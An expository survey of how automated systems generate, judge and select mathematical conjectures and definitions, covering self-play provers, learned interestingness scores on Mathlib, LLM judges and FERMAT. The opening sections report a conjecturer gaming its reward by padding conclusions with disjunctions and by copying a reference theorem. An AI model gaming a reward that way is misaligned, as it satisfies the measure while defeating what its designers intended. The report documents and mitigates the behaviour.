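The Guide is another copy of the model that scores each conjecture between 0 and 1 for how relevant it is to the unsolved problem and how cleanly it is stated. If the prover succeeds in one of eight attempts, a conjecture with a Guide score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.79, while a messy one with a score of 0.2 receives 0.18. Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions by reading conjectures, noting their flaws and telling the Guide to penalize those flaws.

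Without the Guide, the conjecturer learned to make problems hard without making them better. Over 80% of its conjectures eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Such a conclusion is true if any one of its parts is true, so the conjecturer can add parts without adding any mathematics. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the original problems.

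The Guide therefore improved the style of the conjectures a great deal but had much less effect on proving. From fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the version with the Guide would eventually solve 67.1% of the 3,323 problems and the version without it 65.5%. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. The padded conjectures were apparently almost as good for training as the clean ones.

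Showing the conjecturer the unsolved problems mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both these problems and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training on the 3,323 problems. The conjecturer still produced many statements that were hard for the prover, but they were "completely useless" for solving more of the original problems. The full system reached an estimated final solve rate 7% higher than ordinary training did. It also solved more of the problems than a model almost a hundred times its size did with four attempts at each.

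The prover can therefore learn more from one conjecture than from another with the same solve rate. The direct way to measure this is to train a copy of the prover on some new conjectures and test it, but that takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes an estimate that takes less. Training on a proof shifts the model's parameters in some direction, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the direction for a conjecture's proof and the direction for a reference proof. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

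In the Lean experiments, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the prover had already solved, and the conjecturer could see that theorem. The conjecturer learned to copy it. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, and a separate check found that many were the same theorem with different names. To prevent this, CompassPlay multiplies the reward by a novelty factor:

$$\text{reward} = \cos(\text{angle}) \times (1 - J)$$

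J is the overlap between the symbols in the two statements, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). From round 60 on, fewer than 0.5% of conjectures were near-copies.

With the novelty factor, the prover matched the results of a plain solve-rate reward using 40% less computing time. After 150 rounds the totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 of the 3,323 problems. Each version ran only once, so the difference of 21 problems could be due to chance. Over the first 115 rounds, the copying version solved about three more problems on average than the solve-rate version. Rewarding novelty alone did slightly worse than the solve-rate reward. The novelty factor stopped the copying, but novelty by itself did not make conjectures useful for training.

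The factor also compares symbols rather than meanings. Minimo's long version of e = e shares few symbols with "e = e", so it would count as mostly new.

### Good exercises and good theorems

Dong and Ma compare STP's conjectures to the exercises that mathematicians use to sharpen their skills, which are often variants or combinations of known theorems. An exercise is useful if someone learns from it, even if nobody would expect to publish the answer. The training value of a statement is how much it improves a particular prover at a particular time, while its mathematical value is its interestingness. The weak claim about remainders may have training value but has almost no mathematical value. Euclid's theorem has no training value for a prover that always proves it, but this doesn't reduce its mathematical value.

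A conjecture's training value also depends on technical choices that have nothing to do with mathematics. When Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with a different algorithm, its answers to a given problem became nearly identical. It then tended to succeed on all of its attempts at a conjecture or none of them, so few conjectures remained at the edge of its ability. Since the conjecturer gets no reward for either outcome, it had almost nothing to learn from.

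Rewarding difficulty can still help mathematics indirectly, because a stronger prover can prove better theorems. But Kleene's theorems, LeanWorkbook and the 3,323 Lean problems all came originally from people, so the gains on them show that self-play helps with questions somebody has already chosen. An open-ended prover has no list of chosen questions to keep its exercises relevant. In Bailey and colleagues' closest experiment to this situation, the conjectures were hard but didn't help with the human problems.

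Theoretical work on self-play has the same gap. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) models theorems as points in a network and links two only if every prover in a given class is almost equally likely to prove either one. One type of conjecturer moves at random along these links. The model represents what provers can prove but not what is worth proving, so nothing in it would keep the conjecturer away from an endless region of trivia.

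A designer could let the conjecturer generate exercises freely, use them for training and then discard them, and apply a separate criterion to decide what the prover keeps or reports. Some researchers hope instead to build a single loop that values conjectures both for training and as results worth keeping. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Towards Automated Mathematical Discovery* describes a project to build a conjecturer and prover around a formal measure of interestingness based on utility and novelty, but gives no results.

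## Learning from what mathematicians single out

A designer can decide what a prover keeps or reports without starting from a theory of value. Mathematicians have already chosen which theorems to put in introductions, lists and textbooks, and the designer can look for a score that reproduces those choices. Companies train chatbots in a similar way. People say which of two answers they prefer, and a program fits a score that agrees with them as often as possible. Gangloff applied this inverse approach to theorems, inferring values from choices that people had recorded for their own purposes instead of asking for ratings.

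### Three records of what people chose

Gangloff calls anyone who selects results an evaluator. His main data are 237,115 theorems in Mathlib, together with the choices of three groups of evaluators:

- **Main results.** The people who write a Mathlib file can list its main results at the top. They marked 3,205 theorems in this way.
- **Curated lists.** Four lists link to 414 notable theorems. One is a list of 100 famous theorems that people use to compare proof assistants, and another covers an undergraduate curriculum.
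- **Named results.** The comments on 1,684 theorems give them a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

These groups mostly chose different theorems. Of the theorems that are listed or named, only a tenth are both, and the other pairs of groups overlap even less.

Gangloff then describes each theorem by 15 features that a program can compute as soon as the theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the ratio of proof length to statement length, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, and how evenly its proof draws on different subfields. Others measure how unexpected the wording is to a language model, which never sees the theorem's name. Proofs are longer in some subfields than in others, so he converts each feature to a percentile among theorems of the same subfield. The score is a weighted sum of these percentiles:

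$$\text{score}(x) = w_1\,p_1(x) + w_2\,p_2(x) + \dots + w_{15}\,p_{15}(x)$$

Suppose a score used only two features, with a weight of 2 for the chain of earlier results and −1 for unexpected wording. A theorem at the 90th percentile for the chain and the 30th for wording would score 2 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5. One at the 40th and 60th percentiles would score 0.2. Logistic regression fits the weights so that a higher score corresponds to a higher chance that the evaluator chose the theorem.

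Gangloff tests a score by computing its AUROC on files that were not used for fitting. The AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen selected theorem above a randomly chosen unselected one. If the selected theorems score 8 and 5 and the others score 6, 4 and 2, the selected theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 5 and 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

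### Features against a judge model

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length / statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
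| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combined features beat every single one, including the ratio that some systems use as their whole criterion. Later use adds almost nothing to them: including it changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. A prover could therefore apply the score as soon as it has a proof, without waiting to see who uses the theorem. (Definitions are different, since their later use predicts people's choices better than their form does.)

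The study also gives evidence on whether to reward conjectures for being hard. Gangloff gave a prover 32 attempts at each of 8,539 theorems. It proved 38% of randomly chosen theorems at least once, but only 8% of those that people had singled out and 17.5% of unselected theorems of similar length from the same file or subfield. So the theorems people choose tend to be harder. But difficulty alone predicts which theorems they choose only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.56. Adding it to features that a program can compute from the proof raises the AUROC by about 0.01.

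The judge model in the table is Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024. Gangloff asked it to rate each result from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark theorem. The judge saw only the statement, which put it at a disadvantage because the features also describe the proof. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs for about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on main results and named results, and better on curated lists (0.820 against 0.775). A larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B, gave very similar ratings, but it also dates from 2024, so the near-tie between features and judge may not hold for current models.

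Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on curated lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. He argues that the judge isn't just recognising famous statements, because it leads by about as much on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of landmarks, and it doesn't lead on named results. Either way, the advantage comes from knowing how people have treated a theorem, and a prover's new theorem has no such history.

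These scores are not nearly good enough for a finished filter. If the score of 0.783 held across the whole library, an average main result would still rank below about 50,000 unmarked theorems.

### Shared weights and individual taste

People may not all value the same things, in which case one score would be a poor compromise. Gangloff tests this by splitting each evaluator's weights into a part that all three groups share and a deviation of their own. He then ranks the theorems with the shared weights alone. For main results, the AUROC falls from 0.783 to 0.758. Since 0.5 is chance, the shared weights keep

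$$\frac{0.758 - 0.5}{0.783 - 0.5} = 91\%$$

of the signal. They keep 99% for curated lists and 98% for named results.

These percentages are slightly inflated, because the shared weights are essentially an average that includes each group's own. A stricter test is to apply one group's weights to another group. Weights fitted to named results rank main results with an AUROC of 0.706, which keeps about 73% of the signal. The features that make a theorem the main result of its file are mostly in its proof, while much of what gets a theorem listed or named is already in its statement.

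The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, that rest on a deep chain of earlier results, and that mix subfields. They also favour theorems that differ from earlier ones and state their hypotheses in full. Gangloff trusts only the signs of the weights, because some features are nearly duplicates and the fit can split the weight between them in many ways.

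Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that algebraists and probabilists, for example, value much the same things in a theorem. Individual mathematicians do differ in taste, but the differences are small compared with what they share. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 prolific authors into two halves and used each half separately to estimate how the author's taste deviates from the shared one. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from different authors.

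The weights also partly carry over to other communities' libraries for other proof assistants. In Metamath's main library, weights fitted on Mathlib work almost as well as weights fitted on Metamath itself for picking out the theorems on the list of 100 (AUROC 0.769 against 0.778). But they fail on Metamath's results with names that don't refer to a person, where the AUROC is 0.416, worse than guessing. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. People name them because they use them constantly, but the score ranks them near the bottom because it rewards long proofs and deep chains.

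The features lose most of their predictive power outside formal libraries. Gangloff extracted 384,000 results from 20,144 research papers from 2010 to 2018 and tried to predict which ones appear in the introduction. Features of the statement reached only 0.529 and features of the proof 0.626, while the judge reached 0.669. This task is harder because it compares a paper's main theorem with its other theorems and propositions instead of with every lemma in a subfield. Informal proofs also leave most of their dependencies unstated, so a program can't compute some of the best features, though a prover that works in Lean wouldn't have that problem.

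### Picking a theorem out from its dull variants

People had already judged every theorem in Mathlib worth including, so the comparisons so far separate main results from useful lemmas and don't show whether the score can distinguish trivia. To test this more directly, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of theorems that people had singled out. Some were special cases, some weaker or more general versions, and some trivial rewordings. For Euclid's theorem, a special case would be that some prime is larger than 1,000, and a weaker version would be that infinitely many numbers are prime or square.

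A prover then proved as many of the variants as it could. This left 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each, and the task was to pick the original in each group. The weights fitted to main results did poorly, partly because they treat length the same way within a group as across the whole library. Gangloff therefore fitted new weights on variants of other theorems. These ranked the original first in 55% of the groups, compared with 21% for a random choice.

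Nearly all of this success came from a leak: the text before each original theorem was written to lead up to it. Some of the features measure how low a probability a language model assigns to a statement, given the preceding part of the file, and using these features alone gave the right answer in 54% of groups. For example, a file leading up to Euclid's theorem would define primes and show that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the theorem follows more naturally than a variant would. An open-ended prover choosing among its own results has no such text, because nobody has yet chosen which result to lead up to.

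To confirm the leak, Gangloff paired each original with an ordinary lemma from the same file. When the language model scored both statements given the text before the original, the original was less surprising in 70% of pairs. When it scored each statement given that statement's own preceding text, the figure fell to 54%.

Without the leaked context, the features picked the original in 33% of groups and the judge in 34%. The features' small gain over chance seems to come from patterns in how the model wrote the variants. Gangloff refitted the weights, leaving out one type of variant at a time and the features that reveal how a variant was made, then tested them on pairs of an original and a variant of the missing type. The refitted weights ranked the original above a weaker version in 55% of pairs and above a more general one in 56%, where guessing gives 50%, but above a special case in only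 16%.

This is a serious limitation for an open-ended prover. A conjecturer that starts from known theorems, as STP's does, produces many variants, such as its weak claim about remainders. Gangloff suggests choosing among variants by what each one lets the prover prove, which takes more work than computing a score.

### Fame, teaching and fashion

People single out theorems for reasons other than how interesting they are. A theorem by a well-known author attracts more citations than an equally good one by an obscure author. Mathematicians usually name a theorem after whoever came first, even if a later version is cleaner or more general. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class.

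Gangloff replies that these influences act on different records. Fame affects citations and names, and teaching affects the undergraduate list, but neither decides what a Mathlib file lists as its main results. A preference that appears in all three records is therefore unlikely to come from only one of these influences. The features also exclude authors and dates, so fame mostly adds noise, which lowers the AUROC without changing what the weights favour. This reply fails if an influence correlates with a feature, for instance if teachers prefer theorems with short statements.

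His reply to the objection about fashion is weaker. He argues that if mathematicians currently care more about some area, its theorems really are more interesting to them, since interest is always relative to an evaluator at a particular time. This settles the objection by definition, but it won't help a designer who wants a prover to find mathematics that will still matter after fashions change.

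Another worry is that the models recognise theorems that have since become well known. Gangloff ran three tests on choices that people made later:

- **Additions to lists.** He fitted weights to the curated lists as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025, then scored the theorems that were in Mathlib but not yet on a list. The AUROC for later additions was 0.80 to 0.85 for the features and 0.85 to 0.89 for the judge.
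- **Citations.** In 4,244 papers, he looked for the numbered results that later papers cite. The features reached 0.569, the judge 0.591, and the two together 0.601. The original authors' own choices did better, at 0.625, using only whether a result was in the introduction and whether it was a theorem, a proposition, a corollary or a lemma.
- **New papers.** On 1,418 papers posted after the release of the language models he used, the judge predicted the results in the introduction with an AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.674 on older papers. The features reached 0.590, compared with 0.526.

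The results on the new papers are good evidence that the models weren't relying on memory, since they can't have read those papers in training. Both scores probably improved on the new papers because the older papers' source files were often incomplete. The list test is less informative about new mathematics, because the judge's highest-ranked additions include Roth's theorem, which dates from the 1950s and was famous long before anyone formalised it.

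A model of past taste may still reject something new. Weights fitted to the papers of 2010 to 2018 predicted the choices in the new papers almost as well as weights fitted to the new papers themselves (0.587 against 0.590). So authors' habits, as far as these features can measure them, have been stable for about a decade. But an average over 1,418 papers would hide a few that were important because they broke with habit. Weights that reward long proofs and deep chains would probably have ranked Erdős's lower bound for Ramsey numbers low, because its proof is so short. The weights give some credit to theorems that are unlike earlier ones, but they penalise wording that is improbable under a general language model, and the first theorems of a new theory might well be worded that way.

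### Asking people directly

Records of choices don't include the reasons for them. Researchers can ask for reasons, though only from small groups. For *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people online who had some college mathematics. Each person spent at least a minute on each of ten problems and then rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Most of the 18 problems in the study came from American school competitions or were variants of them, and one control problem was simply to add 28 and 13. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

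The best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would. R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that another set accounts for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between people and models, and was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. Such agreement is easier to reach with so few problems, one of them as uninteresting as 28 + 13, than it would be among research conjectures.

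The models did much worse at reproducing how far people disagree. Suppose that half the participants give a problem 20 and half give it 80, while a model always gives it 50. The averages match, but every human rating is 30 points away from the model's. Mishra and colleagues measured this gap as the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The gap between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. For eleven of the twelve models, the gap to the human ratings was 15.6 to 21.9 points. The other, a small model called Mistral 7B, came close to the human figure, at 12.4. Pooling the ratings of four models brought the gap down to 9.1. Larger or newer models did no better, and GPT-5 and o3 together had a gap of 20.6.

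People also separated interest from difficulty more than most models did. The R² between the two averaged 0.47 within each person's ratings and was at least 0.9 for the reasoning models. A designer who used a reasoning model as a judge might mostly reward difficulty while believing they were rewarding interest. That would bring back the problem of conjectures that are hard but pointless.

Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various reasons are for finding a problem interesting, such as its having a simple and elegant statement. For each reason, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even over 50 attempts.

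Perhaps the most useful result for a prover is that the models which had matched people on human-written problems did not reliably match them on problems written by language models. Thirty new participants rated a set of these machine-written problems, after the researchers had removed the invalid ones, and the average rating was around 60 out of 100. The best correlation between a model's ratings and theirs was 0.34 (R² = 0.11), which could be due to chance. Everything an open-ended prover produces is machine-written, so a judge that has passed a test on human mathematics still needs a separate test on the prover's own output.

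Experts have answered similar questions about geometry. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) describes a plan to ask experts when they had called a theorem interesting in class, which theorems they would choose, and at least five adjectives that explain each choice. Quaresma and Graziani published an analysis of such a survey in 2026, which Gangloff summarises as finding six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Simplicity is separate from beauty here, as it was for Inglis and Aberdein.

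The list also exposes a weakness in the features. The geometers value surprise in a theorem, whereas Gangloff's weights penalise unexpected wording. These are probably different things. A language model may assign low probability to awkward notation and high probability to a startling fact stated in familiar words, so using its number to measure the geometers' kind of surprise would reward clumsy statements.

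### Letting a model decide

Many systems that propose conjectures ask a language model what is worth pursuing, without any fitting. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, tested judges much newer than Gangloff's. They gave one AI agent a research paper and had it map how related theorems build on one another, recording whether each step weakens a hypothesis, strengthens a conclusion or moves to a new setting. The agent then used the map to propose a conjecture. A second agent worked from the same paper with no prescribed method. For one paper, on relabelling finitely many positions in the two-pile game Wythoff Nim, the second agent proposed a result about relabelling a rectangle of positions, while the agent with the map proposed one that covered a whole family of such games.

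Three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) compared the two conjectures for each of 30 papers, in both orders. They chose the map's conjecture in 50 of the 90 comparisons and the other in 29. In the remaining 11, the judge's choice changed with the order. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers, and who did not know which agent had produced each conjecture, preferred the map's for eight of them.

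The mathematician agreed with the majority of the judges on nine of the 12 papers. Since both tended to prefer the map, they would have agreed on about 53% of papers by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.47. That is moderate agreement, but the figure is rough because it comes from one mathematician and 12 papers.

The judges found the map's conjectures more significant, ambitious and insightful than the other agent's, but less plausible, favouring the other agent's on plausibility by 84 to 39. Training a conjecturer on their verdicts is therefore risky, because rewarding these preferences could push it towards ever bolder claims, as in the field Tao imagines, where people value bold conjectures.

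*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges conjectures inside the system that writes them. Explorer agents develop a conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it. Critic agents check those arguments and judge whether the conjecture has research value. They reject restatements of known results, immediate consequences and superficial changes of parameters. The system accepts a conjecture only when the arguments make real progress toward a proof or refutation and leave a clearly stated gap.

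For each of 20 recent papers, Long and colleagues gave MECA seven earlier papers on the same subject and had it propose the recent paper's conclusion without seeing it. The best attempt for each paper was scored out of 100 for how closely it matched. MECA averaged 69, compared with 48 for a simpler system that drafted a conjecture and revised it five times. The test at least compares conjectures with results that mathematicians thought worth publishing. But people had picked the earlier papers to suit the answer, which removes much of the difficulty of choosing a direction.

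They also had MECA produce 100 new conjectures and gave an automated prover five hours on each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of these 54 to technical difficulty, six to missing assumptions, two to ambiguous wording and two to the lack of any concrete way to start. They conclude that 90 of the 100 were usable problems. The prover's results support that conclusion as far as clarity and difficulty are concerned, but they don't show whether the critics were right about research value, because a clear, hard statement about the digits of numbers could have passed the same test while having little research value.

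Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Moonshine*, describe an agent whose main purpose is to propose significant conjectures. Starting from the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, it asked a similar question about simple neural networks. Such a network turns n numbers into n others by way of N hidden units:

$$F(x) = A\,\sigma(Bx + c)$$

Here A and B are matrices, and σ maps each hidden value to a number between 0 and 1. Moonshine's Neural Jacobian Conjecture is that if the determinant of F's matrix of partial derivatives is positive everywhere, then F never gives the same output for two different inputs.

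When N = n, the proof takes a few lines. The determinant is the determinant of A times that of B times a positive number, so neither A nor B can have determinant zero. Every step of the calculation can then be reversed to recover the input. Moonshine also proved the case N = n + 1, once with each of two language models. In that case, the hidden values of two inputs with the same output would lie on a single line, and the positive determinant rules out a second meeting point on that line. When N = n + 2, the line becomes a plane and the argument no longer works. Chen and Jiang leave the question open. With one input variable, the conjecture is trivial for every N because an increasing function never repeats a value. The smallest open case therefore has two input variables and four hidden units.

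Chen and Jiang consider the conjecture meaningful because a proof would show that this kind of network is unusually rigid, and they say a disproof would help clarify when a condition at each point controls the whole map. But they report no ratings from other mathematicians, and the two proved cases are weak evidence for the remaining cases. The map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has a positive Jacobian determinant everywhere, yet it repeats its values whenever y increases by 2π. A wide enough network can approximate this map and its derivatives as closely as one likes on any bounded region, and it will then repeat values too. For wide networks, the conjecture can be true only if every such approximation has a determinant that is zero or negative somewhere outside that region.

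## Choosing definitions

Moonshine's conjecture about neural networks uses only concepts that people had already defined. An open-ended prover also has to write its own definitions and decide which to keep, which is harder than choosing theorems. A definition is neither true nor false, so a proof checker accepts almost any definition. A definition's worth depends on what people can later state and prove with it.

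Mathematicians define prime numbers to exclude 1. Nothing about 1 forces this, and some mathematicians still listed it as a prime in the early twentieth century. But if 1 were prime, 6 would equal 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and it would no longer be true that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Many other theorems would also need an exception for 1. The case for excluding 1 rests on these theorems, so nobody could find it by inspecting the definition alone.

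### Definitions that come from failed proofs

Mathematicians often settle a definition after the theorems that use it, even though textbooks put definitions first. The philosopher Imre Lakatos told one such history as a classroom dialogue in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). It concerns a pattern that Leonhard Euler noticed in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F seems always to be 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

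The teacher in the dialogue offers a proof:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat on a table.
2. Cut the remaining faces into triangles. Each cut adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
3. Take away triangles from the outside, one at a time, in an order that also leaves V − E + F the same.
4. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

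The students then find counterexamples. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F is 0 instead of 2. One student keeps rewriting the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude each new counterexample, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof had failed. For the frame it is the first step, because a frame with one face missing can't be stretched flat. This suggests defining a polyhedron as simple if it can be stretched flat after losing a face. Euler's formula holds for simple polyhedra whose faces have no holes.

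Lakatos used the term "proof-generated concept" for a concept that people would have had little reason to define before attempting a proof. An open-ended prover produces many failed proofs, and a step that fails repeatedly is a promising place to look for a definition.

### Fruitful and natural definitions

Mathematicians call some definitions natural and others artificial. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden argued in two essays of 2008 that these judgements are more than taste, because later mathematics can show that they were right or wrong. Two definitions of a prime number p, both for numbers above 1, illustrate the point:

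- The only divisors of p are 1 and p.
- Whenever p divides a product ab, it divides a or b.

A whole number greater than 1 can be defined as prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself, or if it divides a product only when it divides at least one of the factors. The two definitions pick out the same whole numbers, but they differ among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole or negative whole numbers. There, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 meets the first condition because its only divisors are 1, itself and their negatives. It fails the second because it divides the second product without dividing either factor. In such number systems, mathematicians now use "irreducible" for the first condition and "prime" for the second. A program like HR, working from a table of whole numbers, would get the same results from both definitions and have no basis for preferring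 either.

Tappenden's main example is the Legendre symbol, which looks artificial. For an odd prime p, the symbol of n is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p, and −1 if it doesn't. These values are useful because the symbol of a product is always the product of the symbols. For example, squares not divisible by 7 leave remainder 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7, so 3 and 5 both have the symbol −1 when p is 7. Their product, 15, leaves remainder 1, so its symbol is 1, which is (−1) × (−1). The symbol also turned out to be a simple case of a much more general construction. A score that penalised definitions with several cases would have given the symbol a lower score.

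A fruitful definition is one that leads to theorems and methods people want. Tappenden's argument gives a designer something to measure, but only after people have developed other mathematics around the definition.

### FERMAT and its textbook

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a measure that could recognise promising concepts earlier. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory from a few starting concepts. FERMAT stores the theory as a knowledge graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with arrows linking each item to those used to make it.

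Like HR, FERMAT creates concepts with production rules, nine of them for definitions. Five steps lead from counting to the primes:

| Rule | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an operation | Adding 1 | Addition |
| Repeat an operation, starting from 0 | Addition | Multiplication |
| "There is some…" | Multiplication | x divides y |
| Count | Divisors of y | Number of divisors |
| Fix a value | Number of divisors = 2 | Prime |

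Four more rules produce conjectures that one concept implies another, that two concepts are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a concept, or that only certain listed examples do. The automatic prover Z3 then runs for up to two seconds on each conjecture.

The program earns one point whenever it produces something on a fixed list of 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, most of them from an introductory textbook on number theory. The items range from basic facts about equality to Goldbach's conjecture. Points are rare, so the program also needs a measure for choosing which concepts to build on in the meantime. In FERMAT, this measure is a short Python function that takes a concept and the current graph and returns a number.

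Tsoukalas and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find good measures. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best measures so far and writes new ones. Each new measure guides FERMAT through 16 one-minute runs, and its score is the average number of points. The process repeats for 64 rounds. In their own version, EvoAbstract, a model also saves useful pieces of code from the best measures every eight rounds for reuse. Without this library, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind.

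The table gives the average number of listed items found from three starting points. The third is a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements, and it had its own list of 67 items.

| Measure | From 0, adding 1 and equality | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Five HR measures, equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| HR's comprehensibility alone | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
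| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution clearly helped, especially when the search started from basic arithmetic. EvoAbstract's library of reusable code may not have helped. Starting from basic arithmetic, EvoAbstract beat FunSearch by 1.57 items, but the standard deviation across its four runs was 10.50, and FunSearch did better from the other two starting points. Comprehensibility was the best of HR's measures, and combining it with the other four gave worse results than using it alone.

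Equality is useful at the start, but even the best evolved measures rated it far too highly, so the program kept building on it and filled the graph with redundant or vacuous statements. For instance, combining equality with itself can give "x = y and y = x", which is just equality again, and an empty theorem that the two are equivalent. AM had the same problem because its rules overrated Compose, which was also useful early.

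The program also reached some good concepts too late. Many items on the list depend on the primes, but by the time FERMAT found the primes, the graph was so large that useful steps involving them were lost among the others. In the finite field, x + x + x is always 0, but the program never conjectured this, even though it had defined the operation x + x + x.

### What rediscovery can show

FERMAT's list was fixed before the program ran, so nobody could read significance into the output afterwards. Lenat's evaluation of AM lacked this safeguard because he named the program's concepts after seeing them. A measure that can't lead a program to the primes is unlikely to lead it to anything deeper.

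But success shows much less about new mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the list so that the production rules could reach every item on it, and nobody can guarantee that the rules can reach a concept that doesn't exist yet. They also included the same idea in several forms, such as "2 divides n" and "n is twice some number", to give the program a smoother reward. The best average, about 24 of 180 items, therefore probably covers fewer than 24 separate ideas.

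The bigger problem is that the reward treats everything outside the textbook alike. A valuable new concept and an arbitrary one such as "contains the digit 7" both get a reward of 0, so evolution selects measures that suit elementary number theory as people already know it. A harder test would evolve a measure on number theory and then count the concepts it finds in finite fields. Success would suggest that the measure captures something more general than one textbook's contents.

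### Form, use and the judge model

Gangloff used the same approach for definitions as he had for theorems. Contributors to Mathlib had listed 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as the main definitions of their files. He tested how well various scores rank the main definitions above the rest.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.549 |
| Features of the definition's form | 0.609 |
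| How much later results use it | 0.677 |
| Form and use, with weights learned on theorems | 0.522 |
| Form and use, with weights learned on definitions | 0.682 |

Later use accounts for most of the result for definitions, and adding the features of form improves it by only 0.005. This differs from theorems, where form alone had reached 0.783 and adding later use didn't help. Weights that suit theorems are almost useless for definitions, so a prover can't apply one score to everything it produces. The judge model barely beats guessing, which is evidence against the common practice of asking a language model whether a new concept is worth pursuing, though this model dates from 2024.

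Form might still help if it could predict which definitions people will use later. Gangloff tested this on the 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib in July 2024 and that he could trace to a 2026 version, trying to predict which would be among the most used tenth. Form did not improve his predictions once he accounted for how much people already used each definition in 2024. His features were designed for theorems, so better ones may exist, but nobody has yet found a way to recognise a good definition from its form alone.

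How often a definition is used is also an imperfect guide to its importance, since it ranks a main definition below an ordinary one in almost a third of pairs. Gangloff also cites network studies of Mathlib which found that the number of uses reflects technical convenience more than depth.

### Recovering a concept from spheres and tori

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* uses Euler's polyhedra to test whether a useful concept can emerge from the effort to find provable statements, much as Lakatos described. The system has no measure of a good definition.

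The concept is homology, which Henri Poincaré used in the 1890s to explain why V − E + F varies. In homology, the first Betti number b₁ counts the independent loops on a surface that don't enclose a patch of it. The edges of a tetrahedron form three independent loops, but its triangles fill all three, so b₁ = 0. On a torus, the surface of a ring, two loops always remain, one around the hole and one around the tube. For surfaces like these, V − E + F = 2 − b₁.

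The system receives a few hundred surfaces made of triangles. Each surface is described by two tables, one listing the corners each edge joins and the other listing the edges around each triangle. One agent, the conjecturer, can use arithmetic and logic to combine the tables' heights, widths, ranks and nullities (the last two are standard quantities from linear algebra). It searches for formulas that fit the surfaces available to it. The opposing agent, the sceptic, decides how much attention each surface gets and can introduce counterexamples. A round ends when Lean accepts a statement as proved, and the conjecturer then receives its main reward.

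On spheres and tori, the full system found and proved that if b₁ = 0 then V − E + F is not 0. With several separate surfaces in the data, it also proved a statement relating V − E + F to three Betti numbers. When its developers removed one part at a time, the formula for b₁ appeared in 4.6% of statements without the sceptic and 3.2% without the reward for provability, compared with 5.7% for the full system. The formula search alone produced it in none of 750 statements.

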